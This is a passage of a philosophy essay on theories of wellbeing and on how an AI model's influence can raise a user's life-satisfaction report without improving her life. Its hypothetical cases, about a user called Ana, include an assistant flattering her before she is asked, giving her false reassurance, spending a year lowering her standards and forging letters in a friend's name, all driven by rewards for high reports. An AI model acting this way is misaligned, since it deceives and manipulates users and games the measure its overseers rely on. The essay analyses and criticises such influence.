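Trust causes the same problem in Ana's case. The more she trusts the assistant, the less she would resist its influence, so more of that influence passes as autonomous. An assistant that spent a year becoming her confidant before mentioning her standards would pass the test more easily than one that mentioned them right away. Sumner could also apply the test to her trust, by asking whether she would have resisted coming to trust the assistant. But the answer depends on her earlier values, which would need testing too, and so on back to early childhood, when she had no considered values to resist anything with.

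Hawkins's deeper worry is about people whose low self-esteem distorts their view of their lives. Her two examples come from novels. In *The Color Purple*, Celie's husband beats her and tells her for years that she is stupid and ugly. Celie isn't satisfied with her life, but she probably rates it far too highly, because she thinks it is about what someone like her can expect. In *The Shipping News*, Quoyle adores a wife who steals from him and goes off with other men for weeks at a time. Both Celie and Quoyle know they could leave. Telling them the truth about their talents might not help either, since self-esteem depends partly on feeling, and even gifted people can spend years in therapy trying to recover it.

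Quoyle's family was cruel to him, so Sumner might blame his upbringing. Hawkins therefore retells the story without the abuse. Her Quoyle is born unusually sensitive to rejection, which is a fairly common trait. His parents admire good-looking, assertive people, and he is awkward and shy. To avoid the pain of their disapproval, he adopts their standards, fails to meet them, and comes to think he is worth very little. Nobody indoctrinated him, and another child in the same family would have been fine. His attitude comes partly from his own nature, so it is hard to call inauthentic, yet he is a poor judge of what is good for him.

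### Whether autonomy needs a standard of the good

Sumner could add a third condition, adequate self-esteem, but someone would have to decide how much is adequate. Hawkins points out that we usually judge a person's self-esteem too low when we see them making choices that are bad for them. To set the level, we would already need to know which choices are bad for the person, who would then no longer be the authority on their own wellbeing.

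A more modest repair is to describe bad persuasion directly. For example, persuasion might undermine autonomy if the persuader hides relevant considerations, punishes disagreement or cuts the person off from people who think otherwise. The girl's schooling fails this standard, which doesn't imply that subservience is bad for her. The sly version of Ana's case fails it too, however much she trusts the assistant. This is still an outside standard, since it applies whether or not they accept it, but it concerns how people should influence each other's values and leaves open what they should value. Sumner already relies on a similar standard when he requires verdicts to be informed. Hawkins notes that being informed is itself a value, although almost everyone agrees that it improves judgment. Fewer people think that about open inquiry, so the repair makes Sumner's theory somewhat less neutral.

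Autonomy can therefore be defined without a standard of the good life, but the definition will not exclude every case that troubled Hawkins. It counts Quoyle as autonomous in her version of his story, and it counts the housewife as autonomous in a final version where her parents use no oppressive methods and she absorbs their values simply because she trusts them. Anyone who is sure that these two are doing worse than they think needs something besides autonomy to explain why.

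Hawkins denies that this conviction has to rest on an objective list of goods. She thinks the housewife would appreciate the healthier life if she were living it and had values to match. That can't be enough by itself. Ana might appreciate life in a convent if she had a nun's values, but it doesn't follow that she would be better off there. Hawkins adds that the housewife's values prevent her from seeing how bad her acute suffering is, and this seems to make the case convincing. It also brings the explanation close to hedonism, because the explanation then depends on how the woman's life feels.

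Her own proposal treats good and bad lives differently. A good life must be one that the person living it can appreciate, but a life can be bad even if that person is unable to see that it is. On this view, Ana's approval would be necessary for her to do well, but not sufficient, even if it were informed and autonomous.

### Judging by one's own values

Valerie Tiberius and Alexandra Plakias (2010) suggest a different restriction. In their chapter of *The Moral Psychology Handbook*, they draw on psychological research to defend their Value-Based Life Satisfaction Account. Roughly, satisfaction counts toward wellbeing when it responds to how a person's life is going by her own values, the things she cares about in a fairly stable way. A verdict that responds to the weather or to a compliment doesn't count.

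On this account, Ana's increased satisfaction after the false reassurance doesn't reflect how her life is going by her own values, because she values accuracy and her book is inaccurate. We can conclude this without guessing how she would react to learning that the book is inaccurate. The account also limits the assistant's freedom to raise her verdict by suggesting a different way to weigh the parts of her life, since some weightings would ignore things she plainly cares about. Some of that freedom remains, since her values may not fully settle how to weigh them.

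The lowered standards are a harder case. People can talk themselves out of a standard, or be talked out of it, and still care about what it protected. If Ana says that health and a steady income are enough, but misses her friend and still spends her Sundays in the archive, her values probably haven't changed, and her new satisfaction doesn't reflect them. An observer could look for such signs. That is an advantage over Christman's test, which requires evidence about what she would have done in circumstances that never arose.

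But a long enough campaign might change what she cares about too. She might stop missing her friend and lose interest in the archive, and then the account would imply that her 8 counts. Tiberius's later book *Well-Being as Value Fulfillment* develops a theory on which a life goes well to the extent that the person fulfills her values over the long term. The values must be appropriate, meaning that they suit her desires and emotions and she endorses them on reflection. This requirement rules out values that someone professes but doesn't feel, though not values that the assistant has instilled along with the feelings to support them. To rule those out, Tiberius would need a condition on where the feelings came from, and would face the same questions as Sumner.

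### Wronging someone and failing to benefit them

If Ana finds out about the false reassurance, she might complain that it did her no good, even if she was pleased at the time. She might also complain that nobody had a right to deceive her, whether or not she benefited. Only the first complaint is about her wellbeing, and either could be justified without the other.

Quoyle would have been much better off if a friend had forged a letter to get him away from his wife, but he could still have resented the forgery. Now suppose a careful librarian, misled by a faulty source, had assured Ana that her book was accurate. The librarian would not have wronged her, but under the information condition the reassurance would have done her no more good than the assistant's did.

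The two complaints are easy to confuse in cases of manipulation, partly because the autonomy condition relies on words like "exploitation" and "indoctrination", which already express moral disapproval. One way to separate them is to remove the manipulator. Suppose Ana's standards fall just as far during a long convalescence, without anyone trying to lower them. If she seems better off in this version, we probably objected to the sly persuasion because of how the assistant treated her, which gives us little reason to think her wellbeing stayed the same. If she still seems to have settled for less, the problem is with the standards themselves, and a condition about manipulation won't explain it. Sumner could reply that a long illness can also interfere with someone's autonomy. It sometimes does, but he would need to show this without relying on her lower expectations.

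Sumner has a particular reason to exclude manipulated satisfaction, because he accepts welfarism, the view that only wellbeing matters morally in itself. If a lie raised Ana's wellbeing and harmed nobody, a welfarist would have no objection to it. Petersen gives an example in which combining welfarism with Sumner's theory of wellbeing is awkward. You have time to visit one of two dying acquaintances in hospital, and would go only to spare your conscience. One would be delighted because he would think you had come out of affection, though if he knew the truth he would say the visit had done him no good. The other already knows that you don't like him and would enjoy the visit a little. Sumner's views together imply that the second man's small benefit counts morally but the first man's delight does not. Petersen thinks this can't be right, although he allows that the problem may be welfarism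 rather than the theory of wellbeing.

Someone who rejects welfarism needs the authenticity condition less. She can hold the unrestricted theory, accept that the false reassurance made Ana better off, and still condemn it because people have a claim not to be deceived. But she could not condemn it as report-only influence.

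## Hedonism: how life feels, whatever the person's verdict

Hedonists think Ana's life goes well to the extent that it feels good, so they don't need to sort her verdicts into authentic and inauthentic ones. To them, her opinion of her life matters only because holding that opinion can feel good or bad and can lead to other feelings. Defenders of hedonism have long argued that the pleasures of the mind are more reliable and last longer than those of food, drink and sex, so the theory doesn't recommend the life that the word "hedonist" suggests in everyday English.

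Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, divides the theory into three claims. Every episode of pleasure is good in itself for the person who has it, every episode of pain is bad, and nothing else is good or bad in itself for anyone. The value of an episode depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts. The value of a life, or of any part of one, is the sum of the values of the episodes in it. If h(t) is how pleasant Ana's experience is at time t, with negative numbers for unpleasant experience, then her wellbeing over a month is

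W = ∫ h(t) dt

where the integral runs from the start of the month to the end. Her standing evaluation, E, doesn't appear in the formula. It can change W only by changing h.

### The case for hedonism

Heathwood tests whether something is good in itself by comparing cases that differ only in that thing. Giles falls into a coma after an accident and dies two days later. In one version the rest of his body is perfectly healthy, and in another he has a slightly bruised kidney. Being healthier in the first version seems to do him no good. But suppose he wakes for a few moments, is happy to see his family in the room, and slips back into the coma. Heathwood is inclined to think, without great confidence, that those moments were good for him.

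This supports the claim that feeling good is good for people, which few philosophers deny. To show that nothing else is good for them, hedonists often appeal to the experience requirement. Under this principle, which Sumner accepted in 1992, nothing benefits or harms people unless it affects their experience. If one of Ana's colleagues secretly despised her, and this never affected anything she saw, heard or felt, it may seem that it did her no harm. But the principle does not imply hedonism. Someone could agree that something must affect Ana's experience to benefit her, and still hold that the benefit consists in something other than pleasure, such as her coming to approve of her life.

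Hedonism also gives plausible answers in cases that are difficult for theories based on verdicts. On this view, Plant's burning dog is worse off because it suffers, and Feldman's Timmy is doing well because he enjoys his parties. Hawkins's housewife is doing badly if her life feels as bad as it sounds, however she acquired her values.

### A short glow and a long friendship

Suppose we could score how pleasant each moment of Ana's life is. One point-hour is one extra point of pleasantness for one hour. The numbers below are illustrative.

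In case (a), the assistant's praise leads Ana to think well of her life, and that thought makes her feel 3 points better for 10 minutes, a gain of 0.5 point-hours (3 × 1/6). In case (e), she spends 40 hours of the next month with her old friend, and each hour is 0.5 points more pleasant than it would otherwise have been, a gain of 20 point-hours.

| Influence | Report | Extra pleasantness | Duration | Gain in wellbeing |
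|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise just before the question | 6 to 8 | 3 points | 10 minutes | 0.5 point-hours |
| Repaired friendship | 6 to 8 | 0.5 points | 40 hours | 20 point-hours |

The friendship does Ana forty times as much good as the praise, but the developer sees only the reports and would count the two influences as equally successful. Strictly speaking, the praise is a mixed influence, because it does her a little good (half a point-hour). The assistant probably couldn't match the friendship by praising Ana forty times a month, because she would tire of the compliments.

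Case (b), the remark about other people's answers, comes closer to changing only the report, since she feels just as she did before. Lowering her standards, in case (c), may or may not change how she feels. If she used to lie awake regretting the lost friendship and now sleeps soundly, she is better off, whether the persuasion was open or sly. If she revises her verdict but is as lonely on Sundays as ever, only the report has improved. She might even end up worse off if, having decided that she doesn't need a close friend, she never writes to the one she lost and so misses the 20 point-hours.

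Adding up a small gain over many hours favors the friendship, but the same method leads to a well-known objection. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart imagined an oyster-like life with very little consciousness and only a slight excess of pleasure over pain at each moment. If it lasts long enough, its total exceeds that of any human life, and hedonism implies that we should envy it. Heathwood points out that theories that count pleasure as one good among several face the same difficulty, because enough pleasure could outweigh the other goods. One response is to judge a life as a whole instead of adding up its moments. That would complicate the comparison between Ana's glow and her friendship, though a sensible way of doing it would probably not rank the glow higher.

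### Being pleased with one's life

So far pleasure has been something a person feels, like the warmth of a bath or the taste of a peach. Philosophers call this sensory pleasure, in contrast to attitudinal pleasure, which is being pleased that something is so. Heathwood's example is being pleased that his dog is lying next to him. Feldman, whose objections to life-satisfaction theories came up earlier, is the best-known defender of hedonism based on attitudinal pleasure.

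One reason to give the attitude priority is that pleasures don't seem to share any particular sensation. A foot massage feels quite unlike solving a crossword clue. Another is that two people might get exactly the same taste from an olive, yet one might enjoy it while the other finds it disgusting. Both facts make sense if a sensation is a pleasure because of the person's attitude to it. *Pleasure and the Good Life*, a review of Feldman's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, explains that on his view a sensory pleasure is a sensation whose occurrence pleases the person at the time. Our good depends on how intense this attitude is, and the intensity of the sensation matters only if it affects the attitude.

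Ana can be pleased that the bath is warm, and she can also be pleased that her life is going well. According to *What is Good for Spock?* (2019), Feldman later explicitly included contentment or satisfaction with one's life in a longer list of attitudes that count as pleasure. This matters to a dispute about Spock, the *Star Trek* character, whom a critic used as an example of someone who can't enjoy anything but can still be well off. If satisfaction is a kind of pleasure, Feldman's theory can still account for Spock's wellbeing even if he can't enjoy things.

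On the sensory view, Ana's being pleased with her life is more like training in the football comparison, which helps only through what it brings about. If Feldman is right, it is like a goal, because it is itself part of her wellbeing. An influence that makes her more pleased with her life then makes her better off, even if nothing else in her month feels different.

But a favorable verdict doesn't guarantee that Ana is pleased. She might judge that her life deserves an 8 without feeling pleased about it, as a surveyor might judge that a house is sound. Skidelsky argues in *What can we learn from happiness surveys?* that life satisfaction without any feelings would be unrecognizable as happiness, and he borrows William James's phrase "cold-blooded and dispassionate judicial sentence" to describe it. An assistant that argued Ana into such a verdict would change her report without pleasing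 her.

How long the attitude lasts also matters. If being pleased with her life counts only while Ana is thinking about her life, it may add just a few minutes a month. But we ordinarily say that people are pleased about a new job even while they are busy with other things. If the attitude counts all day, even a very faint one worth 0.1 points adds 48 point-hours over 480 waking hours, more than twice as much as the friendship. Attitudinal hedonism would then treat case (c) much as life-satisfaction theory does, and a campaign to lower Ana's standards could benefit her more than anything else the assistant ever did.

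A hedonist can avoid this by insisting that pleasure must be felt. Mason (2007), in *The Nature of Pleasure*, finds it implausible that a pleasure need not feel like anything, and suggests that Feldman should treat taking pleasure in something as an attitude that has a feel. Ana's satisfaction would then count for little while she was too absorbed in her work to feel it. This version seems better for anyone drawn to hedonism because they think how life feels is what matters.

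Heathwood thinks that attitudinal pleasure, being pleased that something is so, is just wanting it to be so while believing that it is. If he is right, a hedonism based on attitudinal pleasure is a kind of desire theory. He therefore advises hedonists to resist this reduction, as Feldman does by declining to define attitudinal pleasure in other terms. On either account, Ana can be pleased about something false. She wants her town history to be accurate and believes that it is, so she is pleased that it is accurate, even though it contains errors.

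### Pleasant deception

Under hedonism, every pleasant moment that the false reassurance in case (d) gives Ana counts just as much as it would if her book were accurate. Robert Nozick raised this kind of objection with his experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people any experiences they like while they believe everything is real. Heathwood's version is useful because it avoids the question of whether anyone would choose to plug in. Someone kidnaps Nora in her sleep and connects her to the machine for the rest of her life. It gives her exactly the experiences she would have had anyway, but now she only seems to climb mountains and play board games with her friends. Many philosophers think this harms her, but hedonism implies that it doesn't, because at every moment h(t) is the same as it would have been without the machine.

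The machine shows that hedonism gives Ana little protection against deception. Suppose that instead of helping her write to her old friend, the assistant answers her letters in the friend's name. If the correspondence is as pleasant as the real friend's company would have been, and she never finds out, it is worth the same 20 point-hours under hedonism. A developer who switched from rewarding high reports to rewarding pleasant experience would remove one incentive to manipulate her but leave the incentive to deceive her in this way.

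Hedonists can repeat that real deceptions tend to be discovered, but Nora never learns the truth. Their main reply is that our reaction to her case is unreliable. Knowledge and friendship have brought us pleasure so regularly that we now think of them as good in themselves, even in an imaginary case where they bring no extra pleasure. *Reviving Hedonism* (Fanciullo, 2020) builds a version of this explanation into reliabilist hedonism, a theory on which people's intuitions about what is good for them track what has reliably led them to enjoyment. Another explanation is evolutionary: an animal that valued survival for its own sake might survive more often than one that valued it only as a means to pleasure. Heathwood notes that hedonists would have to provide evidence for such claims. The evolutionary explanation may also cast doubt on the belief that pleasure is good, since natural selection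 presumably helped shape that belief too.

Heathwood thinks something has gone wrong in the lives of Nora and the deceived businessman, because both lack love and achievement that they cared about, but he isn't sure that what they lack is wellbeing. The businessman ran a serious risk of finding out about the deception, but he never did. A hedonist who takes this view can still say that the assistant wronged Ana by forging the letters.

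Others change the theory. Feldman has a version on which deceived people like Nora have worse lives, and Fanciullo describes an "objective hedonism" that gives more weight to enjoying things that are worth enjoying. If Ana's pleasure in a false belief counted for a tenth as much as usual, the reassurance would be a mixed influence, as it was on one reading of Sumner. But then two months that felt exactly alike could differ in value. John Stuart Mill's claim that some kinds of pleasure are worth more than others, regardless of intensity, has a similar consequence, and Heathwood reports that some people think accepting it means giving up hedonism.

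### How far feelings and evaluations diverge

This matters to a practical hedonist because there is evidence that how highly people rate their lives doesn't closely match how good they feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a pair of large studies from 2010 that used Gallup data. In a worldwide sample, income correlated with people's ratings of their lives at 0.44. Household income correlated with positive feelings at only 0.17, and with negative feelings at −0.09. Squaring these figures gives the share of variation that goes along with income, which is about 19% for life ratings, 3% for positive feelings and less than 1% for negative ones.

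In the United States, income was strongly related to feelings among poorer households but almost unrelated above $75,000 a year. Later research has disputed that plateau, so the worldwide correlations are the safer evidence.

They are still indirect, because two measures can relate very differently to income and be closely related to each other. Life ratings and positive feelings could have correlations of 0.44 and 0.17 with income and still have a correlation as high as 0.96 with each other. Some of the gap may also be noise, since people's feelings vary more from day to day than their views of their lives do. More directly, *The Pursuit of Unhappiness*, a review of Haybron's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that life satisfaction often correlates only weakly with positive feelings, though strongly with negative ones.

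So a hedonist should treat Ana's 8 as weak evidence about how she feels. Researchers can instead prompt people at random times to say how they feel at that moment, and then add up the answers themselves. Heathwood thinks this suits hedonism better than asking for an overall verdict, because many people consider more than pleasantness when they judge their lives, and those who consider only pleasantness may misremember how pleasant their lives have been.

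### Haybron's emotional-state view

Haybron doubts that even a perfect record of Ana's pleasures would show how happy she is. He thinks happiness is a person's overall emotional condition, roughly the opposite of being depressed or anxious. It includes joy, tranquility, vitality and absorption in what one is doing. The pleasure of eating a cracker isn't part of happiness because it doesn't affect this overall condition. Even a brief, intense headache may leave someone's happiness unchanged if they have learned not to let it upset them.

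Happiness in this sense also includes tendencies that a person may not be feeling at the moment. Haybron gives the example of Tom, who is on vacation with an old friend after a divorce. Tom is cheerful most of the time, but twice he bursts into tears for no apparent reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case, in which someone in deep distress stays so busy that her days are mostly pleasant, except for occasional breakdowns in quiet moments. A hedonist about happiness might have to call her happy, but Haybron would not.

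This is a theory of happiness as a state of mind, and Haybron does not think happiness is all there is to wellbeing. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he accepts that someone who had been brainwashed or was on the experience machine could be happy in his sense. He therefore borrows Sumner's idea of authenticity and treats authentic happiness as an important part of fulfilling one's emotional nature, which he counts as an important part of wellbeing.

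Heathwood raises a difficulty for Haybron's view. He imagines a man on a subway platform in a neutral mood who sees his train coming and is happy about it. The man may feel no emotion, in which case some happiness isn't emotional. But Haybron's view can account for something about Ana that a total of her pleasures would miss. An assistant could fill her every free evening with amusing conversation, and she would truthfully say she felt fine whenever it asked. If the power failed one night, she might sit in the dark and cry, and on Haybron's view she would not have been very happy on the other evenings either.

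### Mistakes about one's own feelings

People can be wrong about their emotional condition because they are unaware of much of it. Skidelsky adds that people are poor at predicting how long their feelings will last. In Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*, Olga is truly miserable when her fiancé dies, but she is cheerful by nature and soon recovers, so a questionnaire completed that week would make her seem more deeply unhappy than she is. People can also be insincere without noticing. Skidelsky describes a man on a positive-thinking course who repeats that his life is getting better every day until he says it spontaneously and rates his happiness 8 out of 10, though in sober moments he admits that it isn't true.

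These examples concern lasting happiness, so a hedonist might reply that Ana can at least be sure how she feels right now. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman took this view. He thought people could be wrong about their happiness over a period because they remember it badly, and proposed asking them hour by hour for several weeks. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection*, Schwitzgebel (2007) argues that people make gross mistakes even about their current experience, including their emotions, and even when they reflect carefully. An example of Haybron's makes this easier to believe. You live with a refrigerator that whines, and after a while you stop noticing. When the noise suddenly stops, you realize it had been spoiling your afternoon.

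An assistant could exploit this by reminding Ana of the best evening of her week before asking how pleasant the week had been. It could also teach her a cheerful slogan, or persuade her that the tightness in her chest before work is excitement. Each of these might raise her answer a lot while doing little to improve how she feels. Like a life-satisfaction report, a report of feeling is a number someone gives when asked, and on a hedonist view influence on either can be report-only.

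Skidelsky thinks people are probably reliable judges of their own happiness in general. Those who say they are happy also tend to smile more, for example. In a large survey, some people will be too gloomy about themselves and others too cheerful, and the errors may roughly cancel out. But that depends on the errors being unrelated. If one assistant encourages a million users to overrate how they feel, their errors will all be in the same direction, and averaging won't remove them.

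## Desire and objective-list theories: wellbeing outside the verdict

Under hedonism and unrestricted life-satisfaction theory, Ana's wellbeing depends only on her mental states, which an assistant can change by talking to her. Under most desire theories and objective-list theories, at least part of it depends on things outside her mind. For example, the accuracy of her town history depends on what happened in the town and what she wrote about it, so reassuring her won't correct a wrong date.

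### Getting what one wants

The simplest desire theory counts every desire a person has. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) rejects it because of cases like this. You meet a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly want him to recover. You never meet again, and he recovers without your knowing. It is hard to believe that his recovery makes your life go better.

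What Parfit calls the Success Theory counts only desires about one's own life. He imagines being an exile who can get no news of his children. On this theory, he is worse off if their lives go badly because of mistakes he made in raising them, since he wanted to be a successful parent, but not if an avalanche kills one of them.

Ana's wish to have written an accurate history resembles the exile's wish to have been a good parent. In case (d), the assistant makes her believe that she has what she wants, but the errors stay in the book. Her report rises to 8 and her wellbeing stays where it was, so the influence is report-only. Sumner's information condition led to the same answer, but only through a guess about how she would react to the truth. Here it is enough that she wants the book to be accurate, provided she wants this for its own sake. Heathwood (2006) points out in *Desire Satisfactionism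 and Hedonism* that desire theorists seem to agree on ignoring what people want merely as a means. If Ana wants accuracy only to avoid embarrassment, and nobody ever spots the errors, they do her no harm.

Her wellbeing can also rise while her report stays the same. If an editor fixed the errors before a second printing without telling Ana, she would have more of what she wants and would still answer 6.

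Parfit calls a desire theory summative if it adds up all the relevant desires, with a positive number for each fulfilled desire and a negative number for each unfulfilled one. Stronger desires get larger numbers. In the simplest version,

W = Σ sᵢxᵢ

where sᵢ is the strength of desire i, and xᵢ is 1 if the person has what they want and −1 if they don't. Suppose Ana has four desires, with made-up strengths:

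| Desire | Strength | Left alone | (d) False reassurance | (e) Repaired friendship | Stops wanting the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good health | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| A steady income | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| An accurate history | 3 | −3 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Her old friend back | 5 | −5 | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| Total | | 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 |

Cases (a) and (b) would look the same as leaving her alone, unless she happened to want a compliment.

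### Changing what someone wants

The last column shows how an assistant could raise Ana's wellbeing just by talking to her. In case (c), it persuades her that a good life needs only health and a steady income. She might accept this and still want her friend back. Her total would then stay at 2, and only her report would improve. But if she also stops wanting her friend back, her total rises to 10, which is most of what repairing the friendship would have achieved, even though the friendship is still broken.

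This result depends on treating an unfulfilled desire as bad for her. If it counted for nothing, her total would be 10 both before and after the persuasion, and repairing the friendship would still add 5.

It also depends on which desires we use to compare her two possible lives, one with the persuasion and one without. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Eden Lin. A Same-World theory judges each life by the desires the person has in that life, which is how the table works. An Actual-World theory judges both lives by the desires the person actually has. On an Actual-World theory, the persuasion does Ana no good, because both lives contain good health, a steady income, a faulty book and no old friend, so they score the same whichever set of desires we apply to both. She might also have wishes about what to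 want, which would complicate this. An Actual-World theory would therefore suit anyone who thinks Ana has merely settled for less.

Such theories give wrong answers in other cases. Heathwood imagines someone who doesn't want to try an unfamiliar cuisine but would love it if he tried it. Judged by his actual desires, his usual dull meal is better for him, which seems false. Parfit and Heathwood both favor judging each life by the desires it contains.

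Heathwood accepts a surprising consequence of this. In his example, a billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them and stop missing your old life. If you accept, you will end up with far more of what you then want. Heathwood thinks you would be better off accepting, though he would refuse. Refusing doesn't seem irrational to him, but he leaves open what might make it rational. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* describes a similar pill, which makes a happy person abandon their career and loved ones, and suggests that taking it could be worse for someone who would rather honor their current attachments.

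The unfamiliar meal shows that new desires must sometimes count. But the diner comes to want the food because he has tasted it, whereas the pill would work just as well if the new city were dreadful. A desire theorist could use this difference to discount the desires that the pill produces. They would then have to say which ways of acquiring a desire are acceptable, and would face the same problems that Sumner faced with autonomy.

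### Addiction and global desires

An assistant can also add desires. In Parfit's Addiction case, someone offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. You will always have plenty of the drug. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, though going without for more than an hour would be very painful. You would rather not become an addict, and if you did, you would always mildly regret it.

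If the morning desire has a strength of 8 and the wish not to be an addict has a strength of 2, each day adds 6 to your total. A summative theory therefore implies that whoever injects you benefits you. Parfit finds this implausible and concludes that only global desires should count, meaning desires about your whole life or about part of it considered as a whole. Your preference not to be an addict is global and each morning's craving is local, so on a global theory the injections do you no good.

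Heathwood doubts both the addiction case and the appeal to global desires. He finds it hard to imagine someone strongly wanting something, knowing that they are getting it, still wanting it as it happens, and taking no pleasure in it. If the injection is pleasant, the "addiction" resembles a fondness for morning coffee, and the wish to be rid of it might resemble the guilt that someone with a severe religious upbringing feels about innocent pleasures. He also finds the definition of a global desire obscure. The young Parfit's hope of becoming a philosopher was not about his whole life, and a person could consider this morning's injection as a whole. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood argues that a theory based on people's actual desires can handle artificially aroused desires and several other kinds that critics call defective.

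These are good objections to Parfit's example, but the worry about planted desires arises even without a drug. Suppose the assistant gets Ana to crave a word puzzle every morning and then supplies one. On a summative theory, her wellbeing may rise a lot even if she thinks the habit is silly and her life-satisfaction rating falls to 5.

On a global theory, the assistant can't benefit her by planting a hundred such cravings. It could still benefit her by changing what she wants her life as a whole to contain, and the campaign in case (c) is meant to change those wants.

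### Believing that one has what one wants

Heathwood's own theory, subjective desire satisfactionism, has a different implication for false reassurance. On this theory, Ana benefits whenever she wants something for its own sake while believing she has it. The benefit equals the strength of the desire. If she believes she lacks it, she is worse off by the same amount.

One reason to hold this theory is that it explains the case of the stranger with the disease, whose recovery does nothing for you because you never hear of it. The Success Theory says instead that his recovery doesn't benefit you because it isn't part of your life, but that seems to exclude too much. A team's victory isn't part of a fan's life either, yet the fan surely gets something out of it. Unlike you, the fan knows that things turned out as hoped.

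In case (d), suppose Ana was unsure whether her book was accurate before the assistant vouched for it, so her desire for accuracy contributed zero to her subjective total. That total was 5 (6 + 4 − 5), and it rises to 8 once she believes the book is accurate, so the lie has made her better off. Case (b) still changes only her report, because the remark about other people's answers changes neither what she wants nor what she thinks she has.

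Heathwood regards this as a theory on which wellbeing depends only on a person's state of mind, and it gives the same answers about deception as hedonism does. He allows that someone who dislikes those answers could add a requirement of truth. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* defends a theory of that kind, on which a person benefits only if they are aware that they have what they want. Because nobody can be aware of something that isn't so, the false reassurance is worthless again, while the good answers about the stranger and the sports fan remain. So the case of the stranger supports requiring awareness, but gives no reason to accept a false belief instead.

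### What a fully informed Ana would want

Many desire theorists deal with mistaken desires by idealizing them, which means counting what a person would want if they knew all the facts. In Heathwood's example, a thirsty hiker called Audie drinks from a stream without knowing it contains parasites, and is ill for weeks. She gets what she wanted, but would not have wanted it had she known about the parasites.

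Idealized desires are harder to manipulate. Suppose the assistant had ended Ana's wish for a reconciliation by falsely telling her that her friend used to mock the town history. A fully informed Ana would still want her friend back, so that desire still counts, and the lie has not improved her life by removing her actual wish.

It is less clear how much this protects against honest persuasion. Plant thinks that fully informed desires would be stable, because no new facts or reasons could change them. Heathwood thinks a fully informed person could coherently come to want different things. This seems right, since two people can know everything about an opera and only one of them want to hear it. If the assistant has changed Ana's tastes rather than her beliefs, giving her all the facts might not change them back.

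The protection also has drawbacks. A researcher can ask Ana what she wants but can't ask a fully informed Ana, and it is doubtful that the informed Ana's preferences should govern the actual Ana's life. Heathwood says that with full information he might love sea urchin, James Joyce and the opera, but he actually prefers french fries, Tarantino films and baseball, and would hate being made to switch. A popular revision appeals instead to what the informed person would want for his actual self. But he might despise his ignorant self and wish him ill. Stipulating that he wants only what is good for his actual self makes the theory circular, because it was supposed to explain what is good for someone.

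Heathwood thinks the hiker's case never required any of this. On his view, quenching her thirst was good in itself, but drinking was bad for her overall because the illness frustrated so many of her other desires. This account of the parasites is convincing, but it doesn't help with Ana's lowered standards, since a desire that has disappeared can't be frustrated later.

### Whether life satisfaction is a global desire

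Plant argues that life-satisfaction theory is the same as Parfit's global desire theory. Both are about a person's life as a whole and appeal to the idea that people decide for themselves what makes their lives go well. Plant also asks how anyone could judge how their life is going except by comparing it with how they want it to go. In a more cautious version of the argument, the Happier Lives Institute claims that the two theories agree in every case, but only that they may be identical.

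That caution is sensible, because theories can agree about every case and still be different theories. Parfit points out that an objective list might contain exactly the things that informed people want. A desire theorist would then say being deceived is bad for people because they don't want it, while a list theorist would say they don't want it because it is bad for them.

In a passage that Plant quotes, Haybron distinguishes life satisfaction from desire fulfillment in another way. Life satisfaction is an attitude, while desire fulfillment is a state of the world. Roughly, life satisfaction involves thinking you are getting what you want, and desire fulfillment involves getting it. Plant replies that this is too crude, because Heathwood's subjective theory is a desire theory about states of mind, and Sumner's life-satisfaction theory requires more than a state of mind, since the person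 must not be misinformed.

Plant shows in his reply that each kind of theory comes in both forms. But some life-satisfaction theories still differ from some global desire theories, as in the case of Ana's book. The false reassurance improves her wellbeing if wellbeing is her unrestricted verdict, but leaves it unchanged if wellbeing is the actual fulfillment of her global desires. Plant considers this distinction of little practical importance because his objections apply to both kinds of theory, but it matters a great deal for deciding whether a lie has benefited Ana.

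Even theories of the same form might disagree. Ana could believe that she has everything she wants from her life and still conclude one day that it hasn't amounted to much. Her verdict is then unfavorable, although as far as she knows her global desires are all fulfilled. Plant could say that her gloom reveals another desire she had overlooked. Perhaps it does, but if every unfavorable verdict proves that some desire is unfulfilled, the two theories agree only because nothing could count as a disagreement. People can also have a global desire without a verdict, as when someone wants for thirty years to be a good parent and never assesses their life.

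Plant more plausibly claims that people who judge their lives by certain standards usually want their lives to meet them. If so, Ana's report would be some evidence of how far her global desires are fulfilled, but the false reassurance would make that evidence misleading.

### Goods on a list

On an objective-list theory, some things are good for Ana whether or not she wants them. Heathwood collects several such lists. One, by the philosopher James Griffin, includes accomplishment, autonomy, understanding, enjoyment and deep personal relations. Martha Nussbaum's is longer and adds health, bodily integrity and play.

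By Griffin's list, the repaired friendship in case (e) gives Ana back a deep personal relationship. Lowering her standards in case (c) doesn't give her one, and if she now thinks she is doing just as well without it, she is mistaken. In case (d) she has accomplished no more than before, and she understands her own book less well.

Parfit's examples of things that might be bad for people include being deceived and being manipulated. If those are on the objective list, the false reassurance directly lowers Ana's wellbeing while it raises her report. This is worse than report-only influence, which would leave her wellbeing unchanged.

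Ana's attitudes still matter on most objective lists. Heathwood mentions that having a friend may require some positive attitude toward the friend or the friendship. An assistant that taught Ana not to care about friends could therefore destroy a friendship, but it could not create one by teaching her to think she had one.

Enjoyment and contentment also appear on many lists. If being pleased with one's life is one of the goods, a false reassurance that makes Ana more pleased with hers does her some good. Similarly, the OECD treats people's evaluations of their lives as one component of wellbeing, so raising the evaluation raises that component even if everything else stays the same.

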